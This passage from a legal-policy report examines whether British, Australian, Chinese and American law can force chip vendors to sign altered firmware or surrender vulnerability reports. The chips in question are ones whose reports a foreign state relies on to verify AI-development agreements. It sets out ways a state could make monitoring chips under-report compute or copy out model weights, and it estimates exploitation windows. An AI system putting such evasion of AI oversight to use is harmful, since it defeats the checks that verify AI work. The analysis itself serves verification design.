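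- The list includes acts that conceal a secret operation, but that item does not extend to making false statements or acting dishonestly.

The exception for false statements would help a vendor that had to sign firmware that underreported computing, because the vendor could argue that each report was a false statement to the inspecting state. The government might answer that the exception covers only acts of concealment, or that the chip made the report and the vendor did not. The vendor's argument seems better, since the report would be false only because the vendor had signed the altered code. The government would also have to find a warrant that allowed false reports.

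A company that disobeys a compulsory notice can face a civil penalty of about A$10 million at 2018 rates. It has a defence if complying would require an act in a foreign country that breaks that country's law. A rival state could therefore protect its own vendors from Australian notices by making targeted updates illegal, as long as the vendors signed their updates there. Anyone who unlawfully reveals a notice can go to prison for up to five years. A provider may publish the total number of requests and notices it received over a period of at least six months, which gives customers a little more information than the broad American ranges do.

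### Five chips and the ban on systemic weaknesses

None of the three instruments may require a provider to build a "systemic weakness" or "systemic vulnerability" into a form of electronic protection, or stop it from fixing one. Electronic protection includes authentication, so the ban can cover a chip's signature check. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology", but excludes a weakness selectively introduced into technology connected with a particular person.

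Under this definition, an update for five of the 10,000 chips would probably not be systemic, because five chips are not a whole class and a "person" can be a company, such as the one that runs the data centre. The government could also argue that the signature check would work exactly as before, much as Perino said of the iPhone.

But the Act has a second test for selective weaknesses. They are still forbidden if they are likely to jeopardise the security of information that anyone else holds. This means creating a material risk that an unauthorised third party could reach information that would otherwise be secure. The result therefore depends on how the vendor targets the five chips:

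- **Binding.** This is the method most likely to be lawful, because a leaked copy would not work on the other 9,995 chips.
- **Selective delivery.** A leaked image could run on any of the 10,000 chips, so the vendor would have a good argument that it created a material risk.
- **A hidden trigger.** The government could say that the altered code affects only the five chips where it activates. But every customer would have that code, so the update would be much harder to defend.
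- **Key disclosure.** The Act specifically forbids actions that make systemic methods of authentication less effective, so a demand for a key that every chip trusts would probably fail.

Even in the first case, if the five chips handle data for several of the data centre's customers, the altered firmware might expose all of them. The government could reply that a warrant authorises its access and that the test concerns only access by outsiders. The vendor would then have to show that the firmware also gave hackers a way in.

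The ban thus protects other customers more than it protects the target. This is sensible when police want evidence from one suspect's phone, but it protects an inspecting state poorly, because compromising five carefully chosen chips could be enough to defeat the monitoring without making any other customer less safe.

### Early figures on use

Australia's government publishes annual counts of how often police and similar agencies use the law, but these exclude ASIO's use. In the law's first two reporting periods, those agencies made seven requests in 2018–19 and 11 in 2019–20, and issued no compulsory notices. These figures are old and give little indication of how often the authorities use the law now.

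The powers may have had an effect even if no compulsory notices were issued. A provider has a reason to agree to a voluntary request if it knows a notice could follow, and the law protects it from civil liability if it agrees. An inspecting state would learn little from a count of zero notices if the vendor had cooperated voluntarily.

### Arguments left to a vendor

The British and Australian parliaments have both created powers to make companies build capabilities for the state, so a vendor in either country would have little success with Apple's argument that the legislature had never approved such orders. It would have to argue instead that it is not a covered company, that the notice is disproportionate, or that the update would endanger other customers.

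Under those limits, a British capability notice might still fail because a chip vendor serves too few people, and an Australian notice might fail because the vendor has no safe way to target five chips. But these outcomes depend on the vendor and its product, so a government could get a different result by choosing a larger vendor, or one whose chips already accept updates bound to a single device.

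## China's National Intelligence Law and the duty to cooperate

The central duty in China's National Intelligence Law is a single sentence that applies to every organisation and citizen. Unlike British and Australian laws, the law does not list which companies the government can order to help or what help it can demand, and the sentence does not mention firmware, keys or engineering. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether that sentence lets an intelligence agency order a company to subvert its own products.

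### The text of the law

The Standing Committee of China's legislature passed the law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. Four of its 32 articles matter most to a chip vendor:

- Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates it. They must also keep any intelligence secrets they learn.
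- Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations.
- Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation.
- Article 28 punishes anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work. The agency can recommend that the person's employer impose discipline, and the police or state security officers can give a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. Prosecutors can bring charges if the obstruction is also a crime.

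Translators disagree about *yaoqiu*, the verb Article 14 uses for agencies seeking help. Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security policy, translates it as "demand", while other versions use "require" or "request". The word can mean any of these. The choice probably matters little, because Article 7 already imposes a duty to help.

The Standing Committee amended the law in April 2018, but the amendment does not seem to have changed the central duty. Articles 7 and 14 still appear in nearly the same terms in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order by the FCC, America's communications regulator.

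Under Article 16 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), officials with the right approval can enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take relevant files, materials and items. Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and buildings and install equipment of their own, but they must later return what they requisitioned and pay for any loss.

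Read literally, these powers support key disclosure better than compelled signing. A signing key saved as a file could count as "materials", and a hardware security module is a portable article. Officials who took either would not need to argue about what "assistance" means.

A vendor could cite the Cryptography Law of 2019 in reply. It bars the encryption regulator and related departments from making companies disclose source code or similar proprietary information about commercial encryption. A signing key seems to fit that description, but the ban is part of the rules for supervising the commercial encryption market, so a vendor could not be confident that it binds an intelligence agency.

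### The broad reading

On the broad reading, an intelligence agency can order any Chinese company to do whatever its intelligence work requires. The FCC took this view in 2020 when it barred American telephone and internet companies from spending federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. It gave three main reasons. Article 7 has no apparent limit on the type of help. The law does not define "organization", so the word might include a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. The agencies may also work outside China. (The FCC cites Article 11 for this last point, but it is in Article 10.) The FCC concluded that China could compel even Huawei's American subsidiary to take part in cyberespionage.

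FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, repeated this view in a comment to the FCC and added that the duty applies wherever the firm is located. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, argues that other countries should treat every Chinese citizen and company as a potential intelligence collector. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, wrote more cautiously that China's security laws "may" compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to help.

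The FCC had to decide whether Huawei was too risky to subsidise, so it did not need to settle what Chinese law means. It wrote that it would have found a threat even if a more benign interpretation of the law were possible. Its order is therefore good evidence of how a cautious government judges the risk, but weaker evidence of what a Chinese agency may lawfully demand.

Tanner gives better textual support for the broad reading. The law never defines "intelligence" or "intelligence work", whereas Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence agencies, has detailed definitions and prohibitions. The Chinese law also links intelligence to a concept of national security that covers the economy and society as well as defence. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final version omits them. Tanner doubts that this gives companies much relief,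 and the duty still covers them as organisations.

### Huawei's legal opinion and its critics

Huawei asked Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, for a 37-page opinion and submitted it to the FCC in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, set out four of its claims:

1. No Chinese law empowers the authorities to make Huawei put a backdoor in its equipment.
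2. The law protects companies' legitimate interests, so agents cannot compel a company to act against them.
3. The law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.
4. Officials can demand help with counter-terrorism and counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals.

The first claim accurately describes the law's wording, since no provision mentions backdoors. But Lester Ross, a lawyer in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it does not address what Huawei's duty to cooperate includes. Zhong Lun answered that the law does not compel "malicious activities" and that these would also breach the constitution's protection of privacy, but an agency would probably not regard its own operation as malicious.

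The second and fourth claims depend on someone enforcing the limits. Yang reported that the authorities routinely ask technology companies for data against the interests of the companies and their customers. Officials have also interpreted national security broadly enough to investigate charity workers and Chinese employees of foreign news organisations.

Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, called the dispute over whether the law reaches subsidiaries abroad "a red herring" because anyone who refuses the state will face consequences. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, made a more precise objection, as Reynolds reported in *US Legal Expert*. Clarke argued that a Chinese parent company must obey the Chinese authorities and a wholly owned subsidiary must obey its parent, so the authorities do not need any power over the subsidiary. For a chip vendor,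 where it signs firmware matters more than where it has sales offices. If it signs all its firmware in Shenzhen, an order to the parent company is enough.

Huawei also asked Clifford Chance, a London law firm, to review Zhong Lun's opinion. The firm said the opinion "provides a sound analysis" but stated that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, a paper from Sinopsis, a research group critical of Chinese influence abroad, notes that the review carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as a legal opinion on the application of Chinese law. Despite this disclaimer, Huawei presented the review to European audiences as independent legal advice. The review adds little to Zhong Lun's opinion.

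Sinopsis also notes that one of the opinion's two authors is a Communist Party member, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment or prison. These are good reasons to doubt that Zhong Lun could have published the opposite conclusion, but they do not show that the firm misread the law.

Clarke's main criticism is that Zhong Lun and Clifford Chance both assumed Chinese judges could hold an agency to the wording of the law. He describes the courts as "an arm of the state". Another American scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, disagreed with Clarke and gave the FCC a statement that largely supported Huawei. Clarke acknowledged this in a passage that the blog post *Huawei* quotes.

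### Daum's narrower account

The best case for a narrow reading of Article 7 comes from Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who runs the translation site China Law Translate and did not work for Huawei. He argued in 2024 that the article may never have been meant to make anyone gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law's penalties apply only to people who obstruct intelligence work. That work must be lawful, which might include following China's privacy law.

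Daum found the strongest clue to what "intelligence" means in Article 11, which requires the agencies to collect information about conduct that endangers national security and has some foreign connection, so that the state can prevent, stop or punish it. On this reading, the law is mainly about catching foreign spies and their helpers. But that purpose is harder to accept as a limit on the agencies' work because Article 10 lets them operate at home and abroad "according to their work needs".

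Tanner and Daum disagree most about the penalty for refusing. Tanner notes that the law does not distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to assist, so an official could treat them as the same, whereas Daum treats them as different. In ordinary use, someone who declines to write firmware is not obstructing an investigation, but an official who needed a signature could easily argue that the vendor was blocking the only way to proceed. The law gives the vendor no obvious forum in which to contest that argument.

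Daum's account fits the wording better than the claim that every Chinese company must spy. But Daum accepts that companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, with or without Article 7. Sinopsis takes a much more hostile position but reaches a similar conclusion, describing the law as putting in writing what the party already expected. Repealing Article 7 would therefore do little to reassure an inspecting state.

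### More specific duties of technical support

The phrase "according to law" in Article 7 has two plausible meanings. It might only require the agencies to act lawfully, or it might mean that a company must help only where another law describes the help. Under the second meaning, the vendor's duty depends on the following provisions.

| Law | Who must help | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
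| National Security Law, Article 77 | Citizens and organisations | Necessary support and assistance to security agencies |
| Counter-Terrorism Law, Article 18 | Telecoms operators and internet service providers | Technical interfaces, decryption and other technical support in preventing and investigating terrorism |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Network operators | Technical support in protecting national security and investigating crime |
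| Counterespionage Law, Article 41 | Postal, delivery and telecoms companies, and internet service providers | Necessary support in espionage investigations |

The National Security Law of 2015 is about as vague as the National Intelligence Law, and a vendor can learn almost nothing from it about firmware. It also requires organisations to provide "other assistance" and to perform any duties set out in other laws, according to WireScreen, a company that researches Chinese businesses.

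The Counter-Terrorism Law comes closest to describing engineering work. A "technical interface" in that law is a connection through which the authorities can reach a system or its data, and building one may require new code. An early draft would have made companies install these interfaces in advance and register their encryption methods with the state. The legislature dropped both requirements before passing the law in December 2015, so the law does not impose a standing duty like the one in a British capability notice.

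A company that refuses to help under Article 18 faces a fine of at least 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000), and in serious cases the police can detain the responsible managers for up to 15 days. However, a company that only makes chips is neither a telecoms operator nor, in the ordinary sense, an internet service provider. A vendor that manages chips remotely might count as a service provider, but the order would still need a connection to terrorism.

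The same question about coverage arises under Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023). Article 32 is broader because it forbids anyone to refuse state security officers who are gathering evidence of espionage. It would help officers obtain a vendor's records, but it does not require the vendor to create anything.

The Cybersecurity Law is the most useful to the state. Its support duty, which was in Article 28 until amendments moved it to Article 30 on 1 January 2026, applies to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides network services. Almost any chip vendor qualifies, because it runs a company network and probably an update server.

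The help that a network operator must give is less clearly defined. A vendor could argue that it must help only with networks it runs, not with chips it has sold. It could also cite Article 24 (formerly 22), which forbids suppliers of network products to install malicious programs. The authorities could answer that Article 30 requires technical support without limiting it to the operator's own network, and that code the state has approved is not malicious. The wording allows either argument, but the authorities are more likely to prevail because their own officials would normally apply both articles.

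### Five chips in China and five abroad

Suppose a Chinese vendor supplied the 10,000 monitoring chips in data centres in China, and a foreign government relies on their reports. The Chinese government wants five of the chips to under-report how much computing takes place. Daum's reading of the National Intelligence Law would probably exclude this, because misleading a foreign inspector is not gathering intelligence. Under the broad reading, the state could call it protecting national security. The Cybersecurity Law gives the state a better argument, because the chips are on Chinese territory and Article 30 covers safeguarding national security even when no one is collecting information.

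This makes false reports easier to justify in China than in the United States, where surveillance laws and search warrants are tied to collecting information. The Chinese vendor could object that the reports would violate the agreement with the other state, but it would then be asking an official to put that state's interests ahead of what another part of the Chinese government had called a security need.

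The Chinese government might also want five chips abroad to copy out the weights of a trained AI model. This would be ordinary intelligence gathering, which Article 10 of the National Intelligence Law allows outside China. The Cybersecurity Law gives the government less support here because it covers networks in mainland China. But the vendor would sign the update in China, and nothing in Article 7 or 14 of the National Intelligence Law exempts help that takes effect elsewhere.

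In either case, the vendor would gain little from the distinction between writing code and signing it. Apple could object in 2016 that nobody had ever used the All Writs Act to make a company create software. But Article 14 requires only that the help be "necessary", and the vendor's signature clearly is necessary if the chips accept no other. The vendor might have slightly more room to object to writing the altered firmware if the agency's own engineers could do it.

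The law could also affect American and European vendors. Tanner notes that it does not restrict "organizations" to Chinese ones, and officials could approach a vendor's Chinese employees as citizens. If a foreign vendor let staff in Shanghai sign firmware on their own, those staff might have to sign a targeted update without telling headquarters.

### Whether a company could refuse

In 2019 Huawei gave the FCC a commissioned reply to Clarke, which argued that Huawei could sue the government under China's law on lawsuits against officials if ordered to install a backdoor. The reply cited a public court database with millions of cases in which companies had sought relief from official acts. Although those cases show that Chinese companies sue officials, a court might still refuse to hear a complaint about a secret demand from an intelligence agency.

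Judges can easily decline such lawsuits because the law governing them excludes acts of state in areas such as defence and foreign affairs, and an agency could describe an operation against a foreign data centre as either. Filing a suit does not normally suspend the official's decision, although a court can suspend it to prevent harm that would be hard to repair. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that the country "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that such disputes are rare, so the absence of published precedents is normal.

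The vendor could instead complain under Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law, which lets people and organisations report officials who exceed their powers and forbids retaliation. One English translation calls this a right to "sue", but the Chinese term, *konggao*, means making an accusation to the authorities. Tanner warns that companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. Article 27 has no procedure for suspending a demand while a complaint is under investigation.

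A vendor might gain some time by warning that the image needs more testing, or that the five chips would stop working and reveal the operation. An agency that wanted the update to succeed would have reason to listen. But the delay would last only as long as the agency allowed, whereas a British company can lawfully ignore the disputed part of a notice during a review.

Disclosing the order would be the most dangerous response. Article 7 forbids the vendor to reveal intelligence secrets, and Article 29 provides for up to 15 days' detention even when a leak is not a crime. Telling the inspecting state could bring a far harsher punishment, because China's criminal law allows up to life in prison for giving state secrets to foreigners, and the death penalty if the harm is especially grave. Employees have little incentive to leak at such high risk, which removes much of the protection that comes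 from several people at the vendor knowing about each signature.

Yang found no public example of a company refusing a demand from Beijing for data, other than by leaving the country. Some foreign companies have chosen to leave, but a Chinese chip vendor with its engineers, factories and main customers in China could hardly do the same.

### Party influence and licensing

Chinese officials can also secure cooperation without relying on any of these laws. The FCC treated this pressure separately from Huawei's legal duties, and pointed to government subsidies, employee unions, threats and the party's influence inside companies. Huawei answered that all companies in China, including foreign ones, must have internal party committees. The FCC thought a company headquartered in China would be more vulnerable to such pressure than a foreign company's Chinese branch.

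A chip vendor may need export licences, state bank loans and contracts with government data centres. An official could hint that a licence would arrive sooner if the vendor helped, without citing Article 14 or leaving a document that anyone could challenge. This dependence gives the state influence over a vendor even if the narrow reading of every statute is correct.

The same influence could also work against an order. Several governments have already banned Huawei equipment from their networks, and a major exporter could lose sales worldwide if foreign customers discovered an altered firmware image. Officials responsible for industry might therefore oppose an intelligence agency's order. The vendor's protection would come from a dispute inside the government, which outsiders could not observe or rely on.

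Chinese officials have repeatedly denied making such demands. Li Keqiang, then premier, said that the government "did not and will not" ask Chinese companies to spy on other countries, according to Reynolds. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, acknowledged that organisations must assist intelligence work but said China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. A vendor could quote these statements to an official, but they do not amend the law, and the officials who made them did not run the intelligence agencies.

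### Evidence of orders to Chinese vendors

There is no publicly known case of the Chinese government ordering a vendor to sign subverted firmware. In 2012, the US House intelligence committee investigated the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE and warned that they could misuse their access to customers' equipment, but it did not conclude that they had.

The closest allegation is a December 2021 Bloomberg report that Australian intelligence had traced a 2012 breach of the country's telecoms systems to a Huawei software update containing malicious code. Former officials said that the code recorded communications, sent them to China and deleted itself after a few days. They blamed Chinese spies among the technicians who maintained the equipment. Huawei and the Chinese government denied the report, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew of the operation. If the account is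 accurate, it shows that a state can misuse a vendor's updates by recruiting a few insiders, without ordering the company to do anything. The reported breach also predates the National Intelligence Law by five years.

British inspectors had unusually good access to Huawei's products. For years a centre in Banbury, which Huawei funded and British officials oversaw, examined the company's source code. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious engineering defects, but Britain's cyber security agency did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. The centre also struggled to confirm that the software in British networks matched the code it had examined.

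Many skilled people were looking for tampering in Huawei's equipment, so the lack of a known order is some evidence against crude, widespread tampering. It is very weak evidence against updates aimed at a few devices, because the Banbury engineers studied the code that Huawei gave them, and a firmware image bound to five chips in one customer's data centre might never have reached them.

The public also has fewer ways to learn of an order in China than in the United States. Apple's dispute took place in open court, former employees described Yahoo's email scanner to reporters, and ODNI publishes annual counts of several kinds of surveillance order. China publishes no comparable count of demands under Article 14, and a vendor's staff would risk long prison sentences by describing one to a foreign journalist. An inspecting state should expect no public evidence of how often China has issued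 such orders, or whether it has issued any.

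## China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities to the state

Since 2021, China has required vendors to report security flaws in their chips to the government within two days, often long before customers have a fix. A vendor that complies doesn't write malicious code or sign anything unusual, but it may be giving the state another way into its products. A state that knows of a flaw in a chip may not need the vendor's help to break in, just as the FBI's supplier opened Farook's phone without Apple's help.

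China's industry ministry (MIIT), police ministry and internet regulator issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities on 12 July 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 September. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as a mistake in the code that checks firmware signatures.

### What a vendor must do

The regulations cover hardware as well as software, so a chip vendor in China has the same duties as an app developer. Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a law firm's summary, list these duties. The vendor must keep a channel open for reports of flaws and save its records of them for at least six months. Once it discovers a flaw in its product, or hears of one from somebody else, Article 7 requires it to:

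1. verify the flaw immediately, and assess how serious it is and what it affects;
2. tell the supplier, if the flaw is in another company's component;
3. report the flaw to MIIT's database within two days;
4. repair it in good time, and help users who need to act, for example by upgrading their firmware.

The report must give the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical characteristics, dangers and scope. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, called this "the most troubling part of the law" in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. He took it to cover all the technical details, which is slightly more than the wording requires. A vendor could probably describe a flaw's characteristics without supplying working attack code, but a good description would still save an attacker much of the work of finding the flaw.

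The rules set a fixed deadline for reporting a vulnerability but none for repairing it. An official who wanted more time to exploit a flaw could suggest that the vendor test its patch for another month, and no article of the rules forbids this. That would be a much smaller request than asking the vendor to sign altered firmware.

### Who must report

Article 7 of the regulations imposes the two-day reporting duty only on companies that provide the product. MIIT (2021) gave the same account in its published answers about the regulations, mentioning a specific deadline only for product providers. Some commentators describe the duty more broadly. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, puts the two-day duty on network operators, the companies that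 run networks.

| Who | Report to MIIT within two days? | Main duties and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Product providers, such as a chip vendor | Yes | Verify and repair the flaw, and tell affected users |
| Network operators, such as a data centre | No | Verify and repair flaws in their own systems |
| Researchers and companies that find or publish flaws | No, only encouraged | Follow limits on publication and on telling people abroad |
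| Anyone else | No, only encouraged | Do not exploit flaws or illegally collect or sell them |

The difference between requiring vendors to report flaws and encouraging researchers to do so matters less in practice, because a vendor has two days to report a flaw once a researcher discloses it. Companies may also treat encouragement as an order. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software does, and told the foundation that maintains it. MIIT later suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Alibaba had not created Log4j, so its duty to report was doubtful.

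*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, interprets the episode as a sign that researchers must report flaws in other companies' code too. It could also mean that MIIT expected more from a partner than the law required. Either way, a company that depends on the ministry's goodwill would be unwise to treat reporting that is only "encouraged" as optional.

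It is also unclear how far the rules apply to foreign vendors. They cover providers within China, but may not cover a flaw that engineers find at a headquarters in California. Cary and Del Rosso read the rules as covering any company doing business in China, and found a handful of foreign manufacturers on a list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial equipment. At least one foreign company told them that it got no reports from the database in return, and that researchers in China were sending it far fewer reports than before.

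### Silence and fines

Article 9 normally bars researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Publishing earlier requires talks with the vendor and an assessment by MIIT and the police ministry. Researchers also may not exaggerate a flaw's danger or release tools for exploiting it. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish any flaw.

Another part of Article 9 forbids sharing information about undisclosed flaws with "overseas organizations or individuals" other than the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in the 10,000 monitoring chips may therefore tell the vendor, even a foreign one, but not the inspecting state. The article is less clear about a vendor whose own engineers find the flaw. The vendor must warn affected users, but it could argue that the user is the data centre, not the foreign government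 that reads the chips' reports.

A vendor that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach causes serious harm, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). The manager responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. These sums are small for a large chip company, which would probably worry more about losing official favour, as happened to Alibaba Cloud.

### Reporting a flaw and creating one

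The duty to report applies to flaws that already exist. The state cannot choose where a flaw appears, and the same regulations require the vendor to repair it. They do not require a vendor to insert a weakness or sign a particular image. The state would have to rely on the general duty to cooperate with intelligence work to compel either act.

A state that knows of the right flaw can do without the vendor's signature. A flaw like the iPhone 4's would let the state load unsigned firmware. A flaw in running firmware might let the state take control after the chip has started. The chip could still report the digest of the published image, because it measured the firmware before the attack. A third kind of flaw might reveal the secret key that a monitoring chip uses to sign its reports, and the state could then forge reports from a different machine.

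As with a surrendered key, the vendor would not know when the state used the flaw or against which chips. But a flaw is less dependable than a key, because many flaws only crash a device and others require physical access. The state can easily get physical access to chips in its own territory, but it may need a network connection or an agent to reach chips in a foreign data centre.

### Eighty-eight days of exposure

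Suppose an engineer finds a serious flaw in the monitoring chips on day 0, and the vendor reports it to the state on day 2. The vendor releases a signed patch on day 60, and the data centres install it on day 90. The state would know about the flaw for 88 days while the chips were exposed. No patch would exist for the first 58 of those days. During the last 30, anyone could compare the old firmware with the new and work out what the vendor had fixed, so the state would lose much of its advantage over other attackers.

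These dates are illustrative, and a fast vendor would patch sooner. Cary and Del Rosso cite a figure from the security company Mandiant of nine days between report and patch in 2018–19. With a patch on day 9 and another 30 days for installation, the state would have 37 days. Monitoring chips could also take longer to update than ordinary software. If they took an update only every three months and just missed the one around day 60, the patch might not arrive until day 150, which would give the state 148 days. No update can remove a flaw in read-only code, so that exposure lasts until someone replaces the chip.

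Eighty-eight days is close to the several months of large-scale AI work that Baker and colleagues want monitors to detect. To hide work for longer, the state would need a supply of flaws. If it learns of useful flaws at random, λ times a year on average, and can exploit each for 88 days, the chance that it has at least one on any given day is 1 − e^(−88λ/365). That is about 21% for one flaw a year, 38% for two and 62% for four. The state might therefore manage without an order to the vendor if it could wait for a flaw, but it would still prefer an order if it had to alter the chips on a particular date.

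### Where the reports go

MIIT is not an intelligence agency, so the danger depends on who else sees the reports it receives. Cary and Del Rosso traced where those reports go using the regulations, official websites, procurement papers, an annual report and membership lists for four of MIIT's five specialised databases. They could not access the main system, which is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number, and only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m.

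Their chain has four links:

1. The vendor reports the flaw to MIIT.
2. MIIT passes it to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to computer emergencies. The regulations require this.
3. CNCERT/CC runs a database of its own and distributes flaws from it to partner organisations, under the database's published charter.
4. The partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. They also include a contractor for the Chinese military and a university centre that studies both attack and defence.

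These documents show that vulnerability reports can reach the MSS. The study infers that particular reports get there before a patch is ready, with enough detail to be useful, and that hackers then use them. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent" if they ignored such material. That is plausible, but it concerns motive and doesn't show that hackers used the reports.

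One of the study's own findings could mean that MIIT was not sharing its reports with CNCERT/CC. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that MIIT was not passing reports on to the equipment makers, who therefore released no patches. Either failure would produce much the same numbers, and the study acknowledges signs of rivalry between the agencies.

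The MSS also receives flaws more directly, through a separate database it runs, whose 151 partner companies must submit flaws to remain members. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership rules that the companies' minimum quotas total at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. The figures don't show how many flaws the companies actually submitted. The 2021 regulations also encourage people to report flaws to the centre behind this database, so a voluntary report can reach the MSS without passing through MIIT.

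### Defence and espionage

*China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* gives a more mixed account. It appeared the day before the regulations took effect in The Strategist, which is published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research centre in Canberra. It argued that critics had overlooked a real defensive purpose. In 2015 a Chinese security company found flaws in 43.9% of more than two million websites, and owners fixed only 4.7% of them after a warning. A government with that problem has good reason to make vendors repair their products and to want to know whether they have done so.

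According to the article, Chinese spies would probably also use some flaws before vendors could fix them. It described a method for breaking into iPhones that won a Chinese hacking competition in 2018. The organisers reported it to Apple in the usual way, but someone used it for espionage almost from the moment of discovery until Apple released a fix about two months later. This is the clearest known example of the risk between a flaw's discovery and its fix, although it predates the regulations.

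Evidence from after 2021 suggests, but does not prove, that the rules help Chinese state hackers. In 2022 Microsoft reported that these hackers were using more zero-days, flaws for which no patch yet exists, and called the new rules a "likely" cause. But Microsoft had less than a year of data, and hackers can find or buy zero-days without any database. The rules could also serve both defense and offense, since a report that helps one agency defend Chinese networks can help another attack foreign ones. For monitoring chips, the rules' purpose matters less than whether the second agency can see the report, and no published rule seems to prevent that.

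### New evidence and rules in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 hackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the details had leaked from the programme through which it warns security companies about flaws before releasing patches. The next month Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to programme members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Nobody has publicly shown that a report to MIIT led to a leak, but Microsoft evidently thought the reporting duty made leaks more likely.

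The January 2026 amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law strengthened legal liability, as Chambers notes. They raised the largest corporate fines to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for violations with especially grave consequences. These fines appear to apply to a vendor whose unreported flaw caused such consequences. Newer incident-reporting rules partly fill the gap for network operators. Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* explains that they cover harm from vulnerabilities and hardware defects, so a data centre that need not report a flaw may still have to report the damage the flaw causes.

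The police ministry has also drafted a cybercrime law (NPC Observer, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, 2026), but the January 2026 text is a draft for comment and may change. Under Article 25, anyone who wants to probe a network for flaws would need permission from its operator or the authorities, and would have to notify the police five working days ahead. If this applied to foreign inspectors, the inspected state would know when they planned to test the monitoring chips and could restore the normal firmware first. Article 51 would require all network operators to provide "technical interfaces" and decryption to the police and state security agencies, a duty that the Counter-Terrorism Law places on a narrower group.

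Other governments now want early reports too. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in programmes that reward people for finding flaws, warned in 2021 that the biggest problem would come if other countries copied China's rule. Each government would then hold a store of unpatched flaws that its enemies could steal. Starting on 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report within 24 hours only those flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it gives governments much less advance knowledge than China's rule does.

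### The American Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American companies have no general duty to report newly found flaws to their government. The government finds or buys flaws itself and uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which to disclose. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the process as designed to be transparent and as generally favouring disclosure.

The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that obtains a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency, which alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they agree with the first agency's recommendation. If they disagree, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. It weighs the flaw's value for spying and policing against the danger to people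 who use the product. The vendor should normally hear about the flaw within seven business days of a decision to disclose it. The board reconsiders any decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

The process has a large gap for flaws the government obtains under agreements with outsiders. After the FBI opened Farook's iPhone in 2016, Amy Hess announced that the bureau would not submit the method for review, because it had bought the use of a tool without the technical details. Apple therefore learned nothing about the flaw through the process. The government has since said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept.

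The process is also only a policy that a president can change, and it gives vendors no right to be told about a flaw. Still, it gives agencies with a stake in defence, such as the Commerce Department, a part in the decision. China has published no comparable procedure for deciding whether its intelligence services may hold back a flaw that MIIT has received.

The American board would have the least reason to disclose a flaw in monitoring chips if only a rival state used the chips, because keeping the flaw secret would put few Americans at risk. If American data centres used the same chips, the board would also have to weigh the danger to those data centres.

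## What each legal route means for a state that relies on a rival's hardware

A government deciding whether to trust a rival's monitoring chips has to consider all of the rival's legal powers together, because the rival needs only one that works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. It assumes that a cheating state would have plenty of money and expertise. On that assumption, the government also has to consider powers that nobody has yet seen the rival use.

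### Four premises

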